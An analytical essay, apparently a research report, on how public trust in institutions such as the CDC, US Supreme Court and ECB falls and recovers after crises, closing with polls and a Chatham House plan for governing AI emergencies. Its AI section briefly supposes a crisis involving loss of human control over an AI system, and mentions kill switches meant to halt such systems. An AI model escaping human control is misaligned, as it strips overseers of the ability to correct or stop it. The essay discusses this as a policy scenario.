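In *From rally to reality*, Zoch and Wamsler (2024) followed 6,501 Germans through two rounds of interviews before the pandemic and two during it. They measured each person's trust on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged across nine institutions, including the government, parliament, the constitutional court, the police and the press. In the winter of 2020–21, trust was 0.14 higher than before the pandemic, about a third of a standard deviation. Researchers call this a *rally effect*, a rise in support for the authorities when people face a common threat. A year later, trust was 0.09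 lower than before the pandemic.

Trust in the German government and parliament, which took the biggest decisions, rose most and then fell most, but in the second winter it was still above its earlier level. Overall trust fell below its old average mainly because trust in other institutions, such as the police and social media, declined.

The rally was shorter in Italy, where people trusted politicians less to begin with. Zoch and Wamsler describe a 2019–2022 panel study by Colloca, Roccato and Russo, in which trust in parties and parliament rose strongly but briefly, then fell steeply. Trust in non-partisan and international bodies did not rise, which fits the evidence that trust in the European Central Bank changed little during the pandemic. Experts may not gain some of the goodwill that politicians receive in an emergency.

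### Whether restrictions lowered trust

Because German districts had different rules at different times, Zoch and Wamsler could look for the effect of particular restrictions. For each person, they calculated the share of time since the last interview spent under each kind of rule. In the first pandemic winter, someone who had spent the whole period under limits on private contacts had 0.04 less trust than someone who had spent none of it under them, a small difference compared with the overall rise of 0.14. Curfews had a slightly larger estimated effect, but it could have been due to chance.

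In the second winter, none of the restrictions had a statistically significant effect. When Zoch and Wamsler accounted for restrictions and infection rates, the estimated fall in trust shrank from 0.09 to 0.05, which suggests that long periods of strict rules may explain part of it. But the margin of error widened to include both zero and falls larger than 0.09. Their conclusion that stricter policies explain the later fall in trust is plausible, but these results support it only weakly.

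The first lockdowns seem to have raised trust in government. Dutch and Danish studies that compared people's answers before and after the announcements found higher trust afterwards. Another Dutch study attributed the rise to growing numbers of infections and found that the lockdown explained little of it. Under either explanation, people did not lose trust in their governments for imposing drastic rules at the start, when the danger was new.

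### Trust in other people

Trust in strangers followed the opposite pattern. In *Trust in Time*, Saaranen (2025) studied *social trust*, the belief that most people can be trusted, using the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same people each year. An unusually large share of participants became less trusting in spring 2020, but most of them soon returned to their earlier level. Saaranen thinks this supports "set-point" theory, which researchers first developed to explain why happiness tends to return to a personal baseline after good or bad events.

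The quick recovery of trust in strangers is poor evidence that trust in institutions will recover quickly. In the spring of 2020 people had reason to be wary of strangers, any of whom might have been infectious, but that reason weakened as the danger passed. People can blame a health agency for its decisions, and they may keep blaming it long after the danger has gone. Trust in strangers and trust in government even moved in opposite directions that spring, if Swiss people resembled the Dutch and the Danes.

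### From the agencies to science as a whole

The CDC's losses spread unevenly to other health bodies. Between 2019 and 2021, good ratings of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines, fell by only 4 points. Democrats' ratings rose by 25 points, so the small overall drop partly hides a partisan split. Trust in the FDA and in state and local health officials later fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents. KFF found that between June 2023 and January 2025, before Kennedy took office, trust in the FDA dropped from 65% to 53% and trust in state and local health officials dropped from 64% to 54%.

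Doctors who treat patients kept most of the public's trust. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* describes one long-running survey in which trust in the CDC fell by nearly 20 points and trust in hospitals and doctors fell by about 6. The contrast is sharper in the centre's own survey after the change of leadership. Confidence in people's own doctor or other primary care provider went from 88% in September 2024 to 87% in August 2026, while confidence in the three main federal health agencies fell to about 60% (Medical Economics, 2026), from 74% to 76% in 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year*, 2026).

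Republicans and Democrats seem to distinguish between agencies and science differently. In 2025 only 34% of Democrats rated the CDC well, yet 90% had confidence in scientists. During the pandemic, between 2019 and 2021, Republicans' good ratings of the CDC fell by 54 points and their confidence in scientists fell by 19, about a third as much.

In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found much more confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. Democrats may have found it easier to separate the two groups because they blamed politicians for what had happened to the CDC. The officials whom many Republicans resented in 2021 were doctors and scientists, which made it harder to resent them without also resenting scientists. Even so, in August 2026 half of Americans had confidence in Anthony Fauci, the best-known government scientist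 of the pandemic, compared with 38% for Kennedy, according to Medical Economics.

American experts probably lost support by taking part in emergency government. The agency with the most visible role lost about 15 points more than other agencies, and it had not recovered by 2024. Scientists as a whole lost only about 2 points more than other groups in public life, but the loss among Republicans was large and has lasted. These surveys cannot show how much of the damage came from the rules and how much from politicians' attacks on the people who recommended them.

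They also do not show that Americans want to do without these experts. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that 76% of Republicans think government spending on scientific research is worthwhile, 11 points higher than the share who have confidence in scientists. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 77% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, said that parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school.

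## How much support was lost and how fast it returned

To judge how serious a loss of support is, we need to know how much trust changes in ordinary times. The best evidence comes from Devine and Valgarðsson's *Stability and Change in Political Trust*, which uses six panel studies from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States that together cover 1965 to 2020.

### Ordinary losses

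Most adults' trust in politics hardly changes over many years. The Swiss panel asked people to rate their trust in the federal government from 0 to 10. Over 19 years, 58% of respondents changed their rating by no more than one point, compared with 64% between the first two surveys. The extra time made little difference.

In the Dutch panel, people's answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 1.1 points after about a year and 1.5 points after 12 years. If people kept a running tally, and each year's news moved it up or down independently of the year before, the changes would accumulate to an average difference of about 3.7 points after 12 years.

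Some of the 1.1 points must be noise, since people who answer the same question twice don't always pick the same number. Noise could hide a slow, lasting change, but the correlations suggest there was little such change. Swiss respondents' first answers correlated at 0.61 with their answers a year later, at 0.48 after five years and at 0.47 after 18. Lasting changes would have kept lowering the correlation. Passing influences seem to fade within about five years and leave people near a personal baseline, although those who stay in a survey for 18 years may be unusually steady.

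American answers were much less stable than British ones. The correlation between people's answers in 2016 and 2019 was 0.29, compared with 0.53 in Britain over more than six years. The American panel asked how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right, and many may have been thinking of the president, who changed in January 2017.

Losing an election lowers people's trust more than most events in their own lives do, such as finishing university. When a party left the Dutch government after an election, its voters' trust in politicians fell by about one point on an 11-point scale, while voters whose party entered government gained less. The gap between winners and losers closed after about a year and then reversed for a time. The 2008 financial crisis had an even smaller effect in Switzerland, where average trust fell from 5.67 to 5.40 in a year and rose to 5.76 by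 2011.

Young people's views change more than older people's. One American panel began in 1965, when nearly all its members were 18 or 19, and their answers that year were almost unrelated to their answers 17 years later. In Switzerland, people who were under 16 at their first interview changed most. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (2025) compared Dutch adults with secondary-school students between 2018 and 2022 and found that the students were still revising their trust in politics, while the adults' trust varied around a settled level.

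Because of this stability, Devine and Valgarðsson warn that a long decline in national trust probably means that people's baselines are lower, and that trust would then take a long time to rebuild. By contrast, their results imply that an adult's trust recovers quickly from a single disappointment.

Recent Dutch figures show that trust can decline overall even when it recovers quickly after each disappointment. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* reports that 21% of people trusted politicians and 25% trusted the lower house of parliament, down from a peak in 2020. According to Radboud University, trust rose slightly after the 2023 election but fell again because the parties took so long to form a government and then quarrelled. But trust in civil servants, local government and the EU stayed about the same as a year earlier.

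### The cases side by side

The stock equation gives a rough recovery rate for each case. Suppose an institution loses *L* points of support and is still *G* points short of its old level *n* years after the low point. If nothing else has disturbed it, then:

*r* = 1 − (*G*/*L*)^(1/*n*)

For the ECB after the debt crisis, *L* is 45, *G* is 13 and *n* is 13.4, so *r* is about 0.09. At that rate the ECB would regain half the loss in seven to eight years. Under the equation an institution never quite reaches its baseline, so "full recovery" in the table means regaining nine-tenths of the loss. "Est." marks times calculated from the rate.

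| Institution and shock | Measure | Loss | Recovery rate a year | Half regained | Fully regained | Lower baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, *Bush v. Gore* (2000) | Democrats' support | 28 points | 0.9 or more | Within a year | Within about a year | No |
| Dutch politicians, election defeats | Losing voters' trust, 0–10 | About 1 | About 0.9 | Within a year | After about a year | No |
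| Swiss government, 2008 crisis | Trust, 0–10 | 0.27 | 0.7 or more | Within two years | By 2011 | No |
| CDC, Ebola (2014) | Good ratings | 10 points | 0.5 or more | Within three years | Within three years | No |
| US public health officials, COVID-19 | Confidence | 10 points | 0.33 | Under 2 years (est.) | Not after 4 years, but close | No sign |
| Irish parliament, 2008 crisis | Trust | Steep | About 0.16 | 4 years (est.) | Within about a decade | No sign |
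| US scientists, COVID-19 | Confidence | 14 points | 0.16 | 4 years (est.) | Not after 2 years | Unclear |
| ECB, debt crisis | Net trust, euro area | 45 points | 0.09 | 7–8 years (est.) | Not after 13 years | Unclear |
| US Supreme Court since 2020 | Democrats' confidence (AP-NORC) | 44 points | 0.06–0.07 | 10 years (est.) | Not after 3 years | Possibly |
| ECB in Greece, debt crisis | Net trust | 65 points | 0.03 | Over 20 years (est.) | Not after 13 years | Probably |
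| CDC, COVID-19 | Good ratings | 24 points | About 0 up to 2024 | No sign | No | Possibly |
| Monti's government, austerity (2011–12) | Approval | 38 points | Too short to tell | Not while in office | No | No earlier baseline |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, reports that trust in national governments took about a decade on average to recover from the 2008 crisis. That implies a recovery rate of about 0.2, in the middle of the table.

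A larger loss in the table doesn't necessarily mean more damage. A 45-point fall in the ECB's net trust could mean that about 22% of people moved from trust to distrust, fewer than the 24% who stopped giving the CDC good ratings. The table also compares different attitudes. Approval of Mario Monti's cabinet was specific support, while confidence in scientists probably mixes specific and diffuse support. The Supreme Court is the only institution for which we have a good measure of loyalty over several years, and Democrats' loss on that measure has lasted too.

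A low recovery rate may also mean that an institution kept losing support while regaining some. The CDC's ratings stayed about 24 points below their old level from 2021 to 2024. That could mean no recovery at all, or it could equally mean a true recovery rate of 0.2 offset by new losses of about 5 points a year. Good news, such as the Supreme Court's liberal rulings of 2003, makes recovery look faster than it would have been without it.

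The choice of baseline also matters, especially for confidence in American scientists. Measuring recovery from the lowest poll makes some recovery likely by chance, because an unusually low result tends to be followed by a higher one. This effect matters most for small losses, such as the Swiss one.

These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but they can hardly explain the whole range. Some institutions regained nearly all the support they had lost within a year or two, while others had regained little after many years. If every institution recovered at the same rate, half of a large loss would return as quickly as half of a small one.

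### Why some losses lasted

Three comparisons in the table each look at a single institution. Democrats' support for the Supreme Court recovered within about a year of *Bush v. Gore*, but not after 2022. The CDC regained support after Ebola but had not done so after COVID-19 by 2024. Trust in the ECB is high again in Portugal but still very low in Greece. The speed of recovery evidently varies even for the same institution, depending on what happened and whose trust it lost.

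The number of shocks explains much of this. *Bush v. Gore*, Ebola and the Dutch elections were each over quickly, while the Supreme Court's losses since 2020 came from a series of appointments and rulings, and Greece went through years of cuts. But this explanation could become circular if researchers look for further shocks only where support failed to recover. It also fits the CDC less well, because the agency's ratings did not improve between 2021 and 2024, even though most pandemic rules had ended by 2024.

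The size of a loss could also affect how fast support returns, perhaps because a large loss changes what people believe an institution is. Most of the small losses in the table were reversed quickly, while most of the large ones were not. But the largest losses usually came from repeated shocks, so the effects of size and repetition are hard to separate. The main example of a large loss from a single decision is Democrats' reaction to *Bush v. Gore*, which faded quickly.

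Better conditions do not reliably restore trust, and Greece is the clearest example. According to ot.gr (2026), trust in the Greek government was 7% in 2012, when the country was deep in a depression that shrank its output by a quarter. Unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, but trust in the government also fell, from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. The average across the 38 countries in the OECD's survey rose by one percentage point over the same two years.

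The OECD (2026) suggests that trust may lag behind improvements in the economy and public services. A lag could explain why Greek trust rose slowly, but not why it fell by 8 points while the economy was growing. Greek trust has also risen fast at times. It reached high points in 2015, when a new government took office during the crisis, and in 2020, when the pandemic began, though it never exceeded 37%. These swings look like specific support for particular leaders, or a rally effect, on top of a low baseline.

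Trust in government may depend more on having a say in politics than on money. According to the OECD, trust across its member countries is 47 percentage points higher among people who feel the political system gives them a voice than among people who do not. In Greece the gap is 48 points. The gap between people with and without financial worries is smaller, at 18 points on average and 27 in Greece. But people who trust the government may be more inclined to think that it listens, so we cannot infer from these gaps how much trust a government could win by listening more.

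Support seems more likely to return when the losers expect to win again. Dutch governments are coalitions whose members change, so a party that leaves office has a fair chance of returning. Democrats who lost in 2000 could reasonably expect to win other cases in the Supreme Court, and soon did. Since 2020 they have faced a majority that may last for decades. This explanation has limits, because the CDC has not regained most of the Republican support it lost, even with Republicans in charge.

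An older institution might recover better because it has had time to win over more people. In *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts*, Gibson, Caldeira and Baird (1998) studied opinion of the highest courts in 18 countries, several of them new. People's reactions to decisions fitted positivity theory, and satisfaction was more closely linked to diffuse support for older courts. Their explanation is that an older court has pleased one group after another. If a court pleases business owners in one decade and civil rights campaigners in the next, its total support grows as long as the business owners stay loyal.

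Gibson and colleagues had surveys from essentially one point in time, so they inferred the effect of a court's age by comparing old courts with new ones. But countries with old courts differ in other ways, such as having been democracies for longer. The mechanism also depends on the court pleasing different groups in turn. A court that keeps pleasing the same side does not gain supporters as it ages, which may be why more than two centuries of history did not protect the US Supreme Court's standing among Democrats.

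Age alone did not give the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, a surplus of legitimacy either. Gibson and Caldeira (1998), in *Changes in the legitimacy of the European Court of Justice*, found none in a panel from 1992 and 1993, when the court was about 40 years old. Europeans were then arguing over the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, but Gibson and Caldeira doubted that this fully explained the result. The ECB, by contrast, was highly trusted within a few years of its creation, but lost that trust within a few more years.

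Of these explanations, repeated losses for the same people fit the most cases. This is a judgment about plausibility, not a statistical result, because there are only a dozen rows and almost as many differences between them.

### Distrust that comes and goes

Some people who distrust institutions may be easy to win back, while others have settled views. *Stable or variable distrust?* (2026) separates the two groups using 15 rounds of a Dutch panel survey between 2008 and 2023. The study calculated 6,455 people's individual average trust in government, parliament, parties and politicians, and how much each person's answers varied around that average. It then classified people who were clearly above or below the norm on both measures, leaving about 60% in a middle group.

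| | Steady over time | Variable over time |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 1,364 people | 242 |
| Low trust | 290 | 662 |

Most of the high trusters reported steady levels of trust from year to year, but more than two-thirds of the distrusters reported levels that varied, which is encouraging for institutions that have lost support. The exact numbers depend on the study's cutoffs, and some of the variation may come from careless answers.

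When asked how they would vote, 56% of steady distrusters and 55% of variable ones chose an anti-establishment party, compared with 15% of people with high trust. The study's hypothesis was that steady distrusters would abstain more often than variable ones, but it found no substantial difference.

Even temporary losses of trust mattered. When someone's trust dropped below their own average, they became more likely to favour an anti-establishment party or a mainstream opposition party over the established ones, or to abstain. The influence may also run the other way, according to the study, because anti-establishment parties can make their supporters more distrustful. Still, a dip in trust that lasts only a year can have lasting consequences if an election is held during that year.

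### Emergencies as a source of support

An institution might hope that a rally effect in the next emergency will restore its support. George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% just before the 11 September 2001 attacks to 90% within two weeks, and trust in several European governments rose at the start of the pandemic.

Such rises are less reliable than these famous cases suggest. In *Do Jihadist Terrorist Attacks Cause Changes in Institutional Trust?*, Nägel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) looked for every deadly jihadist attack that happened during European Social Survey interviews in the country attacked. They found eight usable cases between 2003 and 2018, in France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Russia, and compared people interviewed before each attack with people interviewed afterwards.

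On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in parliament was on average 0.14 points higher after a terrorist attack, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust in the police and the legal system did not rise. The clearest increase followed the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015. After the bombing of a Moscow airport in 2011, trust in the police and the courts fell. Nägel and colleagues point out in *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* that even major attacks, such as the one on a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, barely changed trust.

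Eight attacks are too few to rule out a small average effect. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combines about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents and finds a small but statistically significant rally effect. Terrorism tended to have stronger effects on attitudes in studies from the United States or Israel and in studies that questioned people only once. Researchers may also be more likely to publish studies of attacks that changed opinion than studies of attacks that did not. Nägel and colleagues avoided this bias by analysing every eligible attack themselves.

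Germany's rally during the pandemic did not last either, although the pandemic was longer than a terrorist attack and changed how most people lived. Rallies in other long emergencies could last longer, but an institution should not count on an emergency to replace support it has lost.

### The four claims in the image

The claim that support is a stock that persists has the strongest evidence. Swiss and Dutch adults gave similar answers about trust more than a decade apart, despite recessions and changes of government. These panels measured trust rather than diffuse support, but diffuse support should be at least as steady if it is the deeper attitude. The American evidence is weaker because trust in the federal government fluctuates more and Democrats' loyalty to the Supreme Court has fallen sharply.

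A reservoir of loyalty protects an institution when its decisions occasionally go against people. Republicans were furious with the Supreme Court in 2015, but they stayed loyal to it and their approval later returned. Support for democracy itself also survived the recession in Greece and Spain. This protection seems to weaken when the same people keep losing, and it may fail altogether for bodies that never had much loyalty, such as Monti's cabinet.

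Unpopular decisions lower support, as the third claim says, but less regularly than the reservoir image implies. The best example of such a loss is the Supreme Court since 2020. The ECB's disputed bond purchases seem to have reduced trust in it far less than unemployment did. Bad results can lower support even when people don't particularly object to a decision.

The claim that lost support returns slowly, over years, fits the evidence worst, because recovery has no typical speed. Support often recovers from one-off losses within a year or two, faster than the claim predicts. The claim also assumes that support will return if the institution waits, which may be too optimistic for the Supreme Court among Democrats, the CDC, and the ECB in Greece.

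### When different people come back

National averages can make a recovery look complete when the people who lost trust have not regained it. Suppose support for a court is 60 in each of two equal groups, and a run of rulings lowers it to 30 in the first group. If support in the second group later rises to 90, the average returns to 60. The stock equation would then show a full recovery, even though support in the first group is still 30.

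Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, people who wanted to remain trusted members of parliament (MPs) considerably more than people who wanted to leave. Trust then fell sharply in both groups while parliament argued over how to carry out the result. Between March and December 2019, as Boris Johnson won an election on a promise to leave, average trust among Leave voters rose from 1.25 to 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. By June 2020 they trusted MPs more than Remain voters did. Devine and Valgarðsson report that the national average still changed little, from about 3.1 at the start of the period to 3.0 at the end.

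The parties have similarly switched positions on the CDC, with Republicans now rating it more highly than Democrats do, though its average rating has fallen. If Republicans' opinion of the agency keeps improving, its average could rise for years while the people who most readily followed its advice in 2021 still distrust it.

Average trust can also change when nobody changes their mind. Older people with high baseline trust die, and younger people with a different baseline reach voting age. If 2% of adults are new each year and their trust is 10 points lower than that of the people they replace, national trust falls by 2 points in a decade. Repeated cross-sectional surveys cannot distinguish this turnover from a small loss of trust among everyone.

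## Who would manage an AI emergency, and how far the public trusts them

People had known the US Supreme Court, the CDC and their national parliaments for decades before the crises described so far. The bodies most likely to manage an AI emergency are only a few years old, and most people have probably never heard of them. Americans like the idea of independent experts overseeing AI, but we can't infer from this whether they would stay loyal to an agency after it made a decision they disliked.

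### A plan for AI emergencies

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe what governments could prepare before an AI crisis. They argue that countries won't agree on binding rules for AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Such a crisis might be an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to develop, a failure that spreads through banks or power grids, or the loss of human control over an AI system.

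Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in responding to AI emergencies. These public bodies (Britain's is now called a security institute) test advanced models, and at present they mostly do research and give advice. Their agreements with the leading AI companies already give them access that other public bodies lack. Wilkinson and colleagues would also give the institutes more money and place their staff closer to the centre of political power.

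Governments would also decide in advance which conditions count as an AI emergency and automatically trigger emergency powers. Officials could then demand data from companies at short notice, temporarily restrict how AI systems operate, and call on experts and governments abroad. Developers would already have built in "circuit breakers", which block certain model outputs, such as the solution to a problem holding up a chemical attack, and "kill switches", which pause a system or shut it down.

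Wilkinson and colleagues don't propose specific triggers, but they give an example from banking. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have scored the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. A similar trigger for AI would be harder to operate. AI companies hold most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail, so an agency might depend on a company to report that its own system had crossed the threshold.

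The emergency powers would be subject to scrutiny, limits set by the courts and strict transparency. Elected politicians would make their main choices before an emergency, when they wrote the triggers and powers into law. They might have little say during the emergency, but afterwards they could review what happened. The plan leaves open whether an institute or a minister would order a shutdown, which matters because the public may blame whoever gives the order.

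### When technical authority is accepted

Wilkinson and colleagues studied three earlier crises to learn when experts can successfully take charge. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to bypass the usual political obstacles. They think the response was fast because all the major economies were suffering at once, specialists understood the cause, the necessary institutions already existed, and a few of those institutions held most of the authority. Critics complained that the response entrenched technocrats' power, and poorer countries had little influence over the rules that followed.

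The second crisis was WannaCry, a malicious program that locked files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service, where staff cancelled appointments and procedures, and it cost the service £92 million. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical credibility allowed it to coordinate the response. An independent researcher stopped the program from spreading on the evening of the attack by buying a web domain.

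COVID-19 was the case in which expert crisis governance failed. Governments argued about the virus's origin and blamed one another, and expertise became a political issue. Because public trust was low and false information was common, people resisted emergency measures. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that experts' authority is most likely to hold in fields where it is already established, such as finance and cybersecurity, and when a crisis has a clear cause and widely shared harm.

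These cases are limited evidence about public support, because each response is judged mainly by whether it produced new rules and institutions. The response to the financial crisis produced both, but the European Central Bank still lost a great deal of public trust. The Cyber Security Centre asked very little of ordinary people in 2017, so its success doesn't show that they would accept burdensome orders from a new technical body.

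An AI emergency could resemble either WannaCry or the pandemic. Few people would notice if an agency told one company to repair a flaw in its model, but switching off systems that hospitals and employers relied on would disrupt many people's lives to prevent a harm they might never see.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case shows how decisions made by a small circle of experts can look from outside, although nobody declared an emergency. On 5 December 2026, two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

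The public had first heard about the discoveries three days earlier, when three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The three bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

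The companies then said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the flaws weaken the algorithms or break them completely.

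The companies have a good case for this secrecy. They said finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and publishing the methods would help attackers during that time. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

But outsiders could not check the assurance that there was no immediate threat. CyberScoop called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and reported that increasingly dire speculation had filled the gap. Some people feared that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two of the most widely used types, were badly compromised, or that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Anthropic had also just published theoretical weaknesses in two quantum-resistant algorithms, the kind officials wanted everyone to adopt, which probably added to the confusion. The companies said those findings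 were unrelated.

The Rupture Brief, a newsletter, objected that two companies and the officials they consult were gaining private control over knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. Others wanted the government to restrict AI companies' research on cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

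The episode also shows a difficulty with the Chatham House plan, which relies on strict transparency to prevent the misuse of emergency powers. In this case, the missing details were what an attacker would want. A court or a committee of Congress could review such decisions in private, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers. It is too early to know whether the episode has changed anyone's trust in the companies or the agencies.

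### What Americans say about who should regulate AI

Polls from the weeks before the cryptography announcement roughly indicate how much support different regulators would start with. In an October 2026 survey for Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI.

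| Option | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of the people and institutions listed | 17% |

Independent experts were the most popular choice, but about half of Americans did not pick them even though they could choose three options. An AI safety institute with emergency powers would be part of the government, which makes it closer to the new federal agency, picked by only a third, than to independent experts. If people like independent experts because they are outside government, giving them government powers could remove much of their appeal.

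In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question mentions slower development as a drawback, but most people would expect that drawback to fall on the companies. Respondents had little sympathy for the companies' leaders, since 45% had no trust in them at all and another 29% had "not so much". The question also didn't cover who should write or enforce the standards.

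Americans don't have much faith in politicians to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Asked which party they trusted to do a better job of handling AI, 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations.

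Experts may therefore appeal to people partly because the alternatives look bad, as seems to happen with cabinets of experts. Someone who picks experts from a list may simply be rejecting the companies and the politicians.

### An experiment in seven countries

People may also care more about what regulation is for than about who runs it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

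The proposals varied at random in three ways. Their purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either "government authorities" or "technology firms" would develop the rules, which would apply at either the national or the international level. Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, it shows how much each one changes the chance that people choose a proposal. Across the seven countries, the estimates were:

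chance of being chosen (%) = 43.7 + 12.5 if the aim is safety − 2.9 if technology firms write the rules + 2.9 if the rules are international

People would choose international safety rules written by governments, the most popular combination, about 59% of the time. They would choose national innovation rules written by technology firms, the least popular, about 41% of the time. At the national level, they would choose safety rules written by technology firms 53% of the time and innovation rules written by governments 44% of the time. So the purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as who wrote them.

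| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3† | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0† | +1.6† | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0† | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4† |

(Figures are percentage points. † marks estimates that are not statistically significant.)

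Few Americans in the Quinnipiac poll trusted the leaders of AI companies, yet putting the government in charge instead of technology firms made a proposal only 2.8 points more popular in the United States. Distrust of the companies evidently does not lead to much enthusiasm for government control.

The preference for government also seems to be weakly held. Each person considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. The preference was 4 points stronger on the second subject than on the first, and 3 points stronger on the third. This implies that people had almost no preference on the first subject they saw, so some may have formed an opinion during the survey.

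Highly educated, high-income professionals and managers preferred government control 8.6 points more strongly than people with none of these advantages. The people who design emergency plans mostly belong to the first group and may overestimate how many others share their view.

The experiment did not offer independent experts as an option, and neither it nor the American polls described an emergency. People who support safety rules may not accept an order to switch off a system they use.

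### Why liking experts is not loyalty to an agency

People who tell pollsters that they trust independent experts may be imagining experts who agree with them. Their loyalty to a real AI agency is untested until it makes a decision that hurts them, such as withdrawing a system their jobs depend on. Italians also welcomed Mario Monti's cabinet of experts, but many turned against it within months.

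Trust in experts may not carry over to an agency that employs them. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyse World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples and warn against treating trust in scientific experts, government regulators and technology companies as interchangeable. Different kinds of trust do overlap, however. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who trusted their government also tended to trust technology companies (a correlation of 0.44). A new agency would probably get some support from people who trust most institutions, but they might not defend it in a dispute.

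A new agency would also lack the usual sources of diffuse support. Nobody has grown up with an AI safety institute, and it has no symbols like robes and courtrooms to set it apart from the rest of government. Most people would know little about it, so its first major decision could shape their whole opinion of it, as the Supreme Court's 2012 health-care ruling seems to have done for some people who knew little about politics.

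New institutions can gain support from public trust in older ones, as the ECB seems to have done at first. An AI agency might similarly benefit from the reputation of well-known scientists. It would gain less from its connection with the US federal government, because trust in that government is at a record low. Support gained this way can also disappear, as the ECB's did during the debt crisis.

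Pollsters could measure public loyalty to an AI agency by adapting the questions Gibson uses for the Supreme Court. They could ask whether Congress should abolish the agency, or take away its powers, if it kept making decisions that most people disagreed with. The answers would mean little while hardly anyone had heard of the agency, since people can oppose abolishing it without feeling any loyalty to it. Pollsters would learn much more by asking the same people again after the agency's first decision that imposes losses on the public.

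An American AI agency could start with support from both parties. In Navigator Research's survey, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. But that agreement might not survive an emergency. The CDC also had support from both parties before the pandemic, but it soon lost most of its Republican support.

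## Whether expert crisis governance of AI would use up legitimacy

An agency that kept issuing unpopular orders in an AI emergency might lose support faster than it could regain it. The argument that expert crisis governance would use up legitimacy in this way needs four premises:

1. Many people would dislike the experts' emergency decisions.
2. Each decision would lower diffuse support as well as approval.
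3. Decisions would come faster than support could return.
4. Low support would weaken compliance or bring down the arrangement.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so this is a reconstruction. The closest published version is *Binding the Bound*, in which Weiss (2021) discusses American state governors during the pandemic. Weiss argues that state emergency laws let governors make all the substantive decisions and left legislatures only the power to end the emergency, which increased "technocratic agility at the expense of democratic legitimacy". In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) warns that people could resist even AI systems that work well, as they resisted social media platforms, if they don't accept anyone's right to set the rules. Abiri writes about AI systems and the companies behind them, not about crisis experts, and neither author describes legitimacy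 as a stock that runs out.

### Unpopular orders and lost loyalty

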